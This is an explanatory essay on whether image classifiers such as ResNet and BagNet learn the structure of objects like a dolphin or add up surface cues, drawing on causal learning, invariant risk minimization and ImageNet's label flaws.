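# Do Image Classifiers Learn Underlying Principles or Combine Surface Features?

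## Image classifiers and the question about them

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels. Photo apps use classifiers to sort holiday photos, and biologists use them to sort pictures of wildlife. Almost all classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers in the network until its scores are correct on example pictures, so nobody writes the rule that leads from pixels to label.

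Suppose that one of the labels is "dolphin", and that a classifier gives it to 95 out of 100 dolphin photographs it was not trained on. The classifier may have learned the dolphin's body plan, which is a streamlined trunk with a fin on the back, flippers at the sides and flat flukes at the tail, all in a fixed arrangement. Or it may add up many cues, meaning properties of a picture that carry information about its label, such as smooth grey skin, a curved edge and a lot of blue. Either could produce the score of 95. Researchers have argued for more than a decade over which description fits real classifiers.

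### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers. In CIFAR-100, a much-used collection of tiny photographs, each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and every pixel has a value for red, green and blue. That makes 3,072 numbers per picture, as Krizhevsky explains in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. The network puts these numbers through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds, and at the end it has one raw score, called a logit, for each label. A standard formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

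probability of label i = exp(logit i) / (sum of exp(logit) over all labels)

If the only labels were dolphin, whale and sea, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A cue that raises the dolphin logit by 1 multiplies the odds of "dolphin" against every other label by about 2.7, whatever the cue is.

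Training starts with random values for the numbers inside the network, called weights, and a large set of labelled pictures. For each picture, the training procedure computes a penalty, usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. In the example, the penalty is 0.14 if the picture shows a dolphin and 2.14 if it shows a whale. A method called gradient descent then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the penalty, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity compares the weights to knobs, each affecting everything downstream. It credits David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams with demonstrating in 1986 the power of an efficient way to find all the settings by working backwards from the network's output. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun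 and Hinton, 2021) calls it very surprising that such a simple approach works so well.

The training penalty includes no term for features such as fins or flukes. "We don't tell AI systems how to process images," the Brown researcher Thomas Serre said in Brown University's *New tool explains how AI ‘sees’ images* (2023); the system finds its own strategy, and people then measure its accuracy. They use pictures held out from training, because a network with enough weights can memorise its training examples. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures and 100 test pictures for each label.

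### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network slides filters across a picture. Each filter is a small grid of numbers, often three by three. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. Lecture slides from the University of Central Florida show a filter whose three rows each read 0, −1, 1. Its output is zero over a patch of even colour and 3 where the pixels change from dark (0) in the middle column to bright (1) in the right-hand one, so it detects a vertical edge. In general, as Hawley explains in *Noticing a Pattern*, the output is large wherever part of the image matches the filter. Engineers in the 1980s chose the filter's numbers by hand, but training now sets them. A second layer applies new filters to the outputs of the first, a third to the outputs of the second, and so on. Each output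 depends on a square of pixels called its receptive field. With three-by-three filters, this square is 3 pixels wide in the first layer, 5 in the second and 7 in the third. Most networks also shrink the grid of outputs between layers, which makes the receptive field grow much faster. In a network like ResNet-50, which has fifty layers, an output near the end can depend on the whole picture.

A vision transformer can combine information from distant parts of a picture in its first layer, without the slow widening of a convolutional network. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so that a picture 224 pixels wide and high becomes 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds another list, the position embedding, that marks where the patch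 came from. It then uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between patches. For each patch, the network scores how relevant every other patch is, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and updates the patch with the weighted average of the others' information. A patch with a fin can therefore draw on a patch with a tail, however far apart they are. But the position embeddings at first hold no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from data that one patch lies above another, whereas convolutional networks have neighbourhood structure built into every layer. This difference showed in the results. Transformers trained on about a million pictures without strong safeguards against memorising scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, but after training on 14 million to 300 million pictures they matched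 or beat them.

Both designs, then, can in principle take in the arrangement of a whole animal. Neither design forces the network to do so.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-100

Most experiments on this question use networks trained on ImageNet. The name can refer to either a database of about 14 million pictures in more than 21,000 categories or a benchmark of 1,000 categories from a yearly competition, as Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht note in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). "Trained on ImageNet" nearly always refers to the 2012 version of the benchmark, which has 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The organisers never released the test labels, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation set.

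The organisers collected the pictures by taking category names from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and searching for them on image search engines, in English and in translation. They then showed the results, along with a definition, to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who judged whether the object was present. Each category therefore contains pictures that photographers chose to take and upload under that name, except those the workers rejected.

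ImageNet's 1,000 categories include 120 breeds of dog but no category called "dolphin". They do include "grey whale" and "dugong", a sea mammal with a roughly similar outline. They also include "killer whale", which zoologists class as a large dolphin. A separate ImageNet task, in which programs had to locate objects from 200 broader categories, has "whale" and "seal". CIFAR-100 has both "dolphin" and "whale", which it groups with beaver, otter and seal as aquatic mammals. It also has "shark", which it groups with the fish, and "sea". Researchers can test a dolphin recogniser on CIFAR-100, but the animals in its images are blurry and at most a few dozen pixels across. The best-known experiments use ImageNet's larger pictures, and their animals are mostly cats, elephants and birds.

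The labels have more problems than an early check suggested. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found 5 errors. A decade later, in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) compared several groups' re-checks of the validation set. They found that even where the groups agreed, about 6% of the pictures had a wrong label, more than one valid label or no clear label. They also estimate that 15% to 21% of validation pictures show objects from more than one category.

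### Labels, blanks and captions

The training signal described so far is a label, which carries little information. Bengio and colleagues point out that choosing one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits, which is less than 7 bits for CIFAR-100, whereas a single picture takes up 24,576 bits in storage. Any features that separate dolphins from the other 99 categories are enough to keep the penalty low, so training does not require the network to learn anything more about how a dolphin is put together.

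In self-supervised training, the training signal comes from the images themselves. The procedure hides or corrupts part of the data and penalises the network for reconstructing it poorly. A network that has to restore an animal's missing tail needs some record of which parts usually appear next to each other, though it could still do much of the task using local colour and texture. Researchers then typically add a small classifier to the network and train it with labels.

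Other models learn from pictures paired with text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for pictures and one for text. Its training rewards a close match between a picture and its own caption and penalises a match with other captions. To classify a picture, the user writes the candidate labels as phrases and takes the one that matches best, so CLIP needs no training on the benchmark's own labels. Kisel and colleagues ran an open version of CLIP on the training pictures that ImageNet labels "tiger cat", a striped domestic cat. The model labelled only 6.9% of them tiger cats, 57.2% tabbies and 23.8% tigers. Kisel and colleagues trust the last figure as an estimate of how many of the pictures actually show tigers. A network trained on ImageNet's labels, by contrast, lowers its penalty by reproducing such mistakes, if it can find any cue that predicts them. Chatbots that accept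 pictures also combine images with text in training, on a far larger scale and with a full language model attached.

### Two accounts of what the network has learned

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described the older, textbook account layer by layer in *Deep learning*, a review for *Nature*. The first layer detects edges at particular places and angles. The second detects particular arrangements of edges, called motifs. The third may combine motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of those parts. For the dolphin, edges would make a fin, and a fin, a beak and flukes in the right places would make the animal. Six years later, the same three researchers wrote that deep networks succeed because each layer combines the previous layer's features in many different ways to form more abstract ones.

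David Chapman, a writer with a PhD in artificial intelligence, thinks the success has a plainer explanation. Chapman's essay on image classifiers appears in *Gradient Dissent*, the technical companion to *Better without AI*, a book about overlooked risks of the technology. The essay's summary holds that networks get their power from checking, in parallel, for "a vast number of simple, shallow patterns" (Chapman (2025) is the audio edition). These patterns are surface features, meaning cues that go with a label in the training pictures and that the network uses regardless of why they do. Chapman had already suggested in February 2016 that classifiers were probably using colour and texture in ways that "cheat", and the essay relies on later experiments, including one with a network that can only process small patches. The claim covers the networks' successes as well as their failures, since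 a few thousand weak cues, each slightly raising or lowering a logit, can add up to a very accurate classification.

Both accounts include edge detectors in the lowest layers and a great many features. They differ over how far the network combines those features, and in particular over whether the label depends on the parts being in the right arrangement or only on enough of them being present. A network may be able to represent an arrangement without training making it do so. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, said of texture and shape in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that the architecture allows networks to combine local features into global patterns, but "it doesn't automatically happen" when they train on standard pictures. Understanding why dolphins have that shape is a stronger requirement, which a network could fail even if it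 fit the textbook account perfectly.

### Why a high test score does not settle it

Two rules could each produce the label "dolphin", one based on body plan and the other on grey skin, curved edges and water. Their accuracies can differ by at most the share of test pictures on which they give different answers, which is tiny if nearly all dolphin photographs show grey animals in water. If one of CIFAR-100's hundred test dolphins were lying on a beach and the second rule got it wrong, that rule would lose one percentage point on dolphins and a hundredth of a point on the whole test set. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-100 model three times, its scores varied by more than a hundredth of a point.

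More test pictures from the same source would not help, since they would contain the same patterns. Standard theory assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Bengio and colleagues call this unrealistic and note that the best systems tend to do worse outside the lab. ImageNet has some extreme cases. Of the 50 validation pictures for "planetarium", 34 show one building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set, so a network that recognised only that building would score 68% on planetariums. The validation pictures for "canoe" show only kayaks, so a network that told the two apart perfectly would score zero on that class.

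High accuracy rules out some simple explanations of how a classifier works. A classifier cannot reliably identify dolphins in CIFAR-100 from blue water alone, because whales, sharks and the sea are also categories, and it cannot tell apart 120 dog breeds just by detecting fur. A high score shows that the network has found cues that together separate the categories in pictures like these. This sets a minimum on how much information the network extracts, but does not establish what kind of information it is.

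Artem Khurshudov described the difficulty in a 2015 essay, *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears*. If a collection contains 99 leopards and one sofa, a classifier that always answers "leopard" is wrong 1% of the time. Leopard print sofas are rare in ImageNet, so a network that looks for black spots makes almost no extra errors by ignoring the legs, head and tail. It gives the same answers as a network that checks for the whole cat on photographs of leopards, and a different answer only on the sofa.

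## What learning the principle of a dolphin would mean, and how it would show

Photographs usually show leopard spots on a leopard, though sometimes on a leopard print sofa, and they usually show dolphins in the sea. Anyone who wants to separate these pairs needs to know why they occur together, because some are much easier to separate than others.

### How a dolphin photograph comes about

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. In the graph for a dolphin photograph, being a dolphin has arrows to the body plan and the smooth grey skin. The body plan, the skin, the sea, the light and the camera all have arrows to the pixels, because each affects their colours. But being a dolphin has no arrow to the sea. Dolphins and the sea appear together in so many pictures because dolphins live in water, and because photographers look for them there and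 upload the shots in which an animal breaks the surface.

What surrounds an object can be a cause or an effect of its presence. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) gives the example of a car on a road, where the road helps cause the car to be there and the car causes the shadow beside it. Similarly, the sea helps cause a dolphin to be there, and a leaping dolphin causes the splash around it. *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016) hypothesizes that the effects of an object's presence lie mostly inside the box that people draw around it, because many of them are parts of the object. A dolphin's fin and flukes are examples of such parts.

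An arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B. According to *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020), A is a direct cause of B if forcing A to take different values changes how likely B is, with everything else held constant. Forcing a value in this way is called an intervention. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses an old example to show how intervention differs from prediction. The number of storks helps to predict the human birth rate, but a government that brought in more storks would not raise the birth rate.

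A dolphin moved from the sea to a lawn would keep its fin, flukes and skin, and a cow put in the sea would not grow flukes. An experimenter can make the same changes to a photograph with editing software and measure how the classifier's score for "dolphin" changes. If the classifier has learned the principle, that score should hardly change when the edit changes only the background, and it should drop when the edit turns the dolphin into something else.

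### Links that hold from one place to another

Photographing a few thousand real dolphins on lawns is impractical. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a partial substitute, comparing pictures from different sources or conditions, which it calls environments. In its example, 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, against 90% from another. The link between cows and green is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, and the paper takes this as a sign that the link is not a property of cows themselves.

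Their exact criterion applies to a representation, meaning whatever the network extracts from the picture before it decides on a label. A representation passes if the same final classifier is the best possible one in every environment. For the usual training penalties, this amounts to a condition on probabilities:

P(dolphin | representation = h) is the same in every environment, for every value h that the environments share

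Suppose that half the pictures with blue water from a dolphin-watching company show a dolphin, but only one in fifty of those from surfers do. Blue water fails the test because how often it indicates a dolphin differs between the two collections. The outline of a whole dolphin passes if it indicates a dolphin nearly every time in both.

An invariant cue can be a worse predictor than an unstable one. Arjovsky and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits. The label recorded whether the digit was low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), except that they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time everywhere. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. A network with ordinary training scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on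 the test. Another network, which saw the same digits in grey, scored about 73% on both. Judged by its training score, the network that relied on colour looked better by nearly 14 points. (Arjovsky and colleagues also proposed a training method that searches for invariant cues.)

The criterion is only as reliable as the choice of environments. If every collection shows its dolphins at sea, the sea can meet the criterion too. Grey skin is a harder problem, because a dolphin has it on a lawn as well as in the water. A small patch of that skin could therefore pass every comparison in which only the background varies. These comparisons can separate the animal from its surroundings, but separating the arrangement of its body from a patch of its skin would take pictures in which the skin varies too, such as muddy dolphins or charcoal drawings.

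Researchers often call the link between an animal and its background spurious, but they use the word in different senses. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, reviewed 200 papers and read 65 of them in depth. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Machine learning researchers also use the word for cues that are irrelevant to the task, that fail on new data, that a person would not use, or that do harm. A cue can be spurious in one of these senses and not in another. Tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one is a decent guide to the other even though neither causes the other. Similarly, open water is fair evidence of a dolphin for someone sorting pictures taken from a boat. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually depends on what the developer wanted. The background matters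 to the question of principles because it can change without changing whether the animal is a dolphin.

### Does the dolphin cause the picture, or the picture the label?

The arrows run from the dolphin to the pixels, but a classifier starts from the pixels. Schölkopf and colleagues call predicting a cause from its effect "anticausal" prediction, and they think it is very common in machine learning. In their example of a handwritten digit, someone intends to write a 7, the intention causes a hand movement, and the movement produces the image. The classifier has to infer the intended 7 from the image.

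The direction matters because of an assumption about mechanisms: the process that turns a cause into an effect does not depend on how common the cause is. A dolphin's body reflects light into a lens in the same way whether dolphins make up 1% of a collection or half of it. So P(picture | dolphin) can stay the same while the share of dolphins changes. P(dolphin | picture) can't in general, as Bayes' rule shows:

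P(dolphin | picture) = P(picture | dolphin) × P(dolphin) / P(picture)

Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend learning the probability of the picture given the label and working out the rest with this rule, as generative classifiers do. Most image classifiers learn P(label | picture) directly. The assumption covers a change in how common dolphins are, but P(picture | dolphin) still changes if photographers change their habits, because the sea is a separate cause of the pixels. Only the process by which the dolphin's body produces pixels stays the same.

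Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, are more pessimistic about working backwards. They distinguish imitating a mechanism, which means matching its results on familiar cases, from identifying it, which would let a model go beyond them. Even a simple process can be very hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no fast method is known for recovering them from the product on an ordinary computer. They grant that recognition requires much less than a full reversal, since a classifier only has to name a handwritten digit, not reconstruct the writer's brain state. That helps explain why classifiers do so well on familiar kinds of picture, but it gives little reason to expect the same on unfamiliar ones.

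Arjovsky and colleagues reply to Schölkopf in a dialogue between two students, Eric and Irma, at the end of their paper. Eric thinks most image classification runs from cause to effect after all. The label comes from a person who looked at the picture, so the picture causes the label, and the network is trained to imitate that person. If people label consistently, P(label | picture) will be nearly the same everywhere. Irma adds that this would explain why ordinary training works so well on labelled data. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) concludes that, on this view, there is not much to worry about.

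Both can be right about different labels. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if somebody had edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, because the laboratory never looks at the photograph, but it might change a dermatologist's verdict from the photograph. By this test, ImageNet's labels are mostly effects of the pictures, because paid workers checked them by eye. But some of the names they checked may have come from someone who was on the boat and knew what the animal was. Castro and colleagues describe a similar mixture in radiology reports, which can draw on blood tests as well as the scan.

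I think Eric's argument shows only that a correct rule exists and is the same everywhere, because anyone would label a dolphin on a lawn "dolphin". It doesn't show that training finds this rule. The dialogue later lists ways training might miss it: the new pictures may be unlike any in the training set, and a spurious cue may be simpler to detect than the animal. Schölkopf and colleagues had similarly warned that, when predicting effect from cause, a limited set of examples can favour a simple rule that fits only where examples are plentiful. The person who labels the picture also has to work back from pixels to an animal, which is the harder problem, and a network that imitates this person has to solve it too.

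The two views differ in one prediction, which *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) attributes to the 2012 paper and describes as nontrivial. Extra unlabelled pictures should help a classifier that predicts cause from effect but not one that predicts effect from cause, because pictures alone carry no information about a mechanism that only takes them as input. An improvement would not settle the matter for dolphins, however. Castro and colleagues note that unlabelled data can also stabilise an imperfect model for practical reasons, even where, in theory, the model has nothing to learn from it.

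### What a picture can reveal

A zoologist would explain what a dolphin is by its ancestry, and would mention that it is warm-blooded and feeds its young milk. A classifier that receives only pixels and labels can't learn these facts because the pixels don't contain them, so it would be unfair to count not knowing them as a failure to learn the principle.

Some of the consequences are visible in an image, though. A dolphin has horizontal flukes and swims by beating its tail up and down, while a shark's tail is vertical and moves from side to side. A dolphin breathes through a blowhole on top of its head, while a shark has gill slits along its sides. These features separate dolphins from fish, but large whales share them, so a classifier with labels for both "dolphin" and "whale" also needs the proportions of the body and the shape of the head. The rule also has to allow exceptions, such as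 the right whale dolphins, which have no dorsal fin.

A network could learn from pictures, then, which parts a dolphin has, where they sit relative to one another, and how much the parts and their positions can vary. When the animal leaps and bends, its outline changes a great deal, but the head, flippers and flukes stay in the same order along the body. The network would not need to know why the order stays the same. It would also have to handle the many photographs that show only a fin and a strip of wet back. The arrangement isn't visible in these, so even a person who knows dolphins well has fewer cues to go by.

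Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sorts the features a classifier might use into four kinds. A network that tells sweaters from shoes might use features that define the class, such as overall shape; likely signs that people also use, such as shoelaces; likely signs that people don't use, such as a typical fabric texture; and accidents of the data set, such as the background. For the dolphin, the corresponding features might be the body plan, a curved fin above the water, some fine pattern in the skin, and the sea. Freiesleben concludes that networks may use all four kinds.

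Learning the principle therefore depends on how much weight a network gives the body plan, as well as on whether it detects it. Freiesleben argues that even if a network detects a resemblance between part of a panda's coat and a gibbon's, the panda's shape should count for more. A network could detect a dolphin's body plan and still give more weight to a green background when classifying the image.

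### Ten cues and a lawn

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose 1 picture in 100 shows a dolphin, and a classifier uses ten cues, each of which appears in 2/3 of dolphin pictures and 1/3 of the others. Suppose also that the cues are independent within each group, so that the presence of one cue in a dolphin picture doesn't make the others more or less likely, and the same holds for the other pictures.

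The odds of a dolphin start at 1 to 99. A cue that is present doubles them, because it is twice as common in dolphin pictures (2/3 divided by 1/3). A missing cue halves them. If all ten are present, the odds are

1 × 2¹⁰ to 99 = 1024 to 99

which is a probability of about 91%. No single cue is any good, since a picture with just one known cue would have a 2% chance of showing a dolphin. In terms of logits, each cue adds about 0.69 to the dolphin's score relative to the alternative when it is present and subtracts 0.69 when it is missing. The network has only to add.

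Now let four of the ten be sea cues, such as blue water, foam, a flat horizon and glitter, and let the dolphin lie on a lawn. The six cues on the animal are all present and the four sea cues are all missing:

1 × 2⁶ / 2⁴ to 99 = 4 to 99

The probability is now about 4%, although nothing about the dolphin has changed. If the classifier had ignored the sea, the odds would have been 64 to 99, a probability of 39%.

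Ten such cues would classify dolphin pictures poorly even at sea. A dolphin picture has between six and seven of them on average, but the odds rise above even only when at least nine are present, as they are in about 10% of dolphin pictures. With a hundred cues of the same strength, the odds would be above even for more than 99% of dolphin pictures. This is the arithmetic behind Chapman's claim about shallow patterns. But extra cues do not help with a dolphin on the lawn. If forty of the hundred are sea cues, all missing on the lawn, and the usual two thirds of the other sixty are present, then 40 cues are present and 60 are missing, and the odds that the picture shows a dolphin are about 1 to 100 million.

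This result depends heavily on the assumption that the cues are independent, and the causal graph shows why that assumption is wrong. The sea causes foam, glitter and blue water, so they tend to appear together. If the four sea cues always agreed, they would provide only as much evidence as one. The dolphin at sea would then get odds of 128 to 99 (56%), and the dolphin on the lawn would get 32 to 99 (24%). Counting the sea four times therefore makes the classifier's probability too high for the dolphin at sea and too low for the one on the lawn.

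A classifier can add up cues and still recognize a dolphin without the sea. Suppose it has one more cue, "fin, flippers and flukes in the right places", which is present in 90% of dolphin pictures and in 1 of every 10,000 others. That cue alone raises the odds of a dolphin from 1:99 to 9,000:99. With the four sea cues missing, the probability is still 85%. An ordinary classifier computes its logits as a weighted sum at the last step in any case, so what matters is what it adds, which could be patches of skin or a whole body plan that earlier layers have already put together.

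### Freeborn's account of understanding

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the philosopher David Freeborn proposes four conditions a network must meet to count as understanding something, which Freeborn calls systematic understanding. The network must contain an internal model that is adequate for the purpose. This model must track the property in question without memorising it. Stable connections, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, must link the model to the world. Finally, the network must be able to use the model to derive roughly correct answers. For a dolphin recogniser, the property is whether the picture shows a dolphin, and the bridge principles include the camera, the conversion to pixels and the rule that picks the label with the highest score.

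The condition about memorising has a mathematical side. A rule H captures something about a set of data D only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here L is the length, in bits, of the shortest description. The rule, together with whatever it leaves unexplained, has to be shorter than a plain list of the data. This test is hard to apply literally to networks, because a network with millions of weights takes up far more space than a list of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training labels. Freeborn also suggests a looser check of whether the rule's effective length keeps growing in proportion to the number of examples, as a list's would.

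Compression is not enough, because a classifier that relies on the sea has also compressed its training data, though in Freeborn's terms it has compressed noise rather than signal. Freeborn's account therefore also requires robustness, meaning that the answer should stay about the same under changes that leave the relevant structure alone, such as changes of background and lighting in images. The ten-cue classifier gets many answers right without memorising anything, but it fails the robustness test on the lawn. Understanding comes in degrees on this account, so the classifier would count as understanding dolphins a little.

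Freeborn thinks that networks often have real but fragmented understanding, and calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. A network's internal variables may not match natural ones such as "fin" or "tail". Its knowledge may be a patchwork of local rules that no small set of general rules unifies, and a slight change to a picture may change which local rule it applies. Some of the rules may hold only in the training data. Even where the network tracks the right factors, it may mix them together, so that changing how it represents the dolphin's pose also changes how it represents the dolphin's colour.

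A large network can fit its training pictures in many ways, and most of them are patchworks of surface features. Training improves the network in small steps, so it tends to reach a workable patchwork before anything more unified. Once the penalty for errors is low, little pushes the network to reorganise.

Training does sometimes push a network to learn the underlying rule. Freeborn trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got the training pairs right but failed on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%, and by then its scores followed the structure of the addition rule. Freeborn attributes this to a training penalty on large weights, which favours simpler solutions, and to the existence of a simple rule for the network to find.

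It's not obvious that there is such a rule for dolphins. Freeborn's four worked examples are a doughnut-shaped surface, the orbit of Mars, this arithmetic task and the board game Othello, none of which involves photographs. For images, the hypothesis relies on other people's research on shortcuts. Extending it to images is plausible, but the clearest examples of unified understanding come from domains with exact rules.

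One objection is that human understanding is fractured too. People catch balls without solving equations, and few of those who can recognise a dolphin could say whether its flukes are horizontal or vertical. Freeborn accepts this and counts such skills as real understanding. That seems right to me, so piecemeal knowledge is not by itself evidence against a network. The relevant evidence is where its recognition fails. A person may have only a piecemeal grasp of dolphins and still recognise one on a lawn.

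Freeborn also leaves open which changes count as harmless, saying this depends on one's interests, and only sketches a stronger, causal kind of understanding. A system with causal understanding would correctly predict the effects of interventions as well as match what it has observed.

### From local cues to a model of the picture

Surface features and principles are better treated as two ends of a scale. At the low end, a network adds up local cues, and a patch of grey skin counts the same wherever it is. Higher up, it recognises whole parts, such as a fin or a pair of flukes, but still adds them up regardless of their arrangement. At the next level, the arrangement matters, so a fin under the belly makes the label "dolphin" less likely. At the top, the network models how the picture arose, with the animal, its pose, the light and the surroundings as separate causes.

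Kilbertus and colleagues describe what the top of the scale could look like for a cat. A program with a large library of 3D objects would render them from every angle until one matched the photograph, then return that object's name. This would be far too slow without good guesses about where to start, which they suggest an ordinary classifier could supply. The program would not capture the full causal story, which includes the evolution of cats and the tastes of people who post pictures of them, but it would capture enough to recognise a cat in a place where no one had photographed one before.

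A single network may fall at different points on the scale for different images. It might use the arrangement when the whole dolphin is visible and rely on skin and water when only a fin shows. Freeborn's hypothesis suggests such a mixture.

Three kinds of experiment can help show whether a network has learned the principle of a dolphin or combines surface features, but each has limits. Swapping the background shows whether the network relies on the sea, but a network that adds up patches of dolphin skin would still pass. That network would fail if the animal were replaced with a black silhouette, although other networks may also fail simply because they have seen few silhouettes. Moving the fins and flukes to the wrong places tests whether a network checks how the parts are arranged or only counts them, as long as the cutting and pasting doesn't spoil the parts.

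The remaining experiment is to examine the units inside the network, the small elements that each compute one number. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept applies, and removing or altering it must change the concept's role in the network's predictions. A unit that becomes active for flukes but has no effect on the dolphin score would meet only the first condition.

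The table gives the predictions for the dolphin score.

| View of the network | Background swapped (sea to lawn) | Texture removed (silhouette) | Parts rearranged | Network opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It adds local cues | Large drop if many cues lie in the sea; little change if they lie on the skin | Large drop | Little change | Many units respond to small patches; removing any one of them matters little |
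| It adds parts | Little change | Little change if outlines are enough to identify the parts | Little change | Units respond to fins or flukes in any position, and removing them lowers the score |
| It checks the arrangement | Little change | Little change | Large drop | The response of some units, or groups of units, depends on where parts lie relative to one another, and removing them lowers the score |
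| It models how the picture arose | Little change | Little change | Large drop, unless the model allows for an edited picture | Separate variables stand for animal, pose, light and surroundings, and an experimenter can change one without the others |
| Its understanding is fractured | Little change for some pictures, large drops for others | Uneven | Uneven; larger drops where the network uses arrangement | Some units track real parts or arrangements, but most mix several factors |

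## A network that sees only small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, described BagNet, a classifier that can only add up local cues. Its accuracy on ImageNet came within a few points of the ordinary networks of its day. This result was the strongest early evidence for Chapman's side of the argument.

### How BagNet works

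The idea behind BagNet is older than deep learning. In the 2000s, engineers grouped small image fragments into a vocabulary of "visual words". The best image classifiers of the time worked only from counts of how often each word occurred in a picture, much as a spam filter can work from the words in an email without regard to their order. On ImageNet, these bag-of-features models placed the correct label among their five highest-scoring labels for up to 75% of pictures, a measure called top-5 accuracy.

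BagNet keeps this scheme but learns its features through training. Brendel and Bethge took a ResNet-50 and replaced most of its three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, which don't widen the receptive field. They built three versions, with receptive fields of 9, 17 and 33 pixels on a side. The pictures are 224 pixels on a side, so even the largest patch covers about 2% of the image.

The network turns each patch into 2,048 numbers and computes a logit for each label as a weighted sum of them. It then averages each label's logits over all the patches and applies the softmax. So a patch showing a fin adds the same amount to each label's average wherever it is in the picture and whatever surrounds it.

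With 17-pixel patches, BagNet's top-5 accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as that of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. With 33-pixel patches it was 87.6%, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The gap is proportionally larger in errors, since BagNet misses about 12 pictures in 100 and ResNet-50 about 7. But most people would not have expected a network that can't relate an animal's head to its tail to come that close.

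### Five wheels and a fisherman's fingers

Averaging has an exact consequence. Let s(x) be the logit for some label on picture x, and let δ₁ to δₙ be changes to separate parts of the picture, such as painting over a wheel. If the changes are more than q pixels apart, where q is the patch size, then

s(x) − s(x + δ₁ + … + δₙ) = [s(x) − s(x + δ₁)] + … + [s(x) − s(x + δₙ)]

The left side is the effect of making all the changes at once, and the right side is the sum of their separate effects. They are equal because no patch is large enough to overlap two of the changes. Each patch's logit therefore shifts by the same amount whether or not the other changes are made, and these shifts add up when the logits are averaged.

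Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would therefore be better evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. If the patches on each wheel add 2 to the bicycle logit, the frame adds 1.5, the saddle adds 0.5 and the background adds nothing, a bicycle scores 6 and five wheels score 10. A logit difference of 4 multiplies the odds by about 55, so BagNet would classify the wheels as a bicycle with far more confidence.

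Because the network adds up the evidence from each patch, anyone can look up which patches produced a label. Some of the strongest evidence for the tench, a large freshwater fish, came from patches of fingers against a greenish background. Anglers like to hold up a tench for the camera, so fingers predict the label well in ImageNet. They are a clear case of a surface feature, since they have nothing to do with whether a fish is a tench. Text was the main evidence for book jackets, which led the network to confuse them with T-shirts and websites.

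Other patches contained parts of the object itself. BagNet recognised flamingos by their beaks, and eyes and legs mattered for animals in general. Much of the evidence lay along the outlines of objects, and in a photograph of a deer the forest contributed almost nothing. BagNet's score therefore shows that configural shape, the arrangement of parts across the whole object, is mostly unnecessary for ImageNet. It doesn't show that texture or background is enough, because local shape may matter a good deal.

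The strength of each patch's evidence mattered little. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch logit above a threshold with 1 and the rest with 0. At some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 or 4 points of the original. This resembles the earlier calculation with ten cues, where the classifier only had to count how many were present.

### Where patches are enough

Patch-only models are still used, mostly in medicine, where doctors want to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) cut each chest X-ray into 64 squares of 64 by 64 pixels, ran the same network on each square separately and averaged the logits. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with a finding scores higher than one without it. Averaged over ten findings, it was 0.907 for the patch model and 0.908 for the same type of network applied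 to the whole X-ray.

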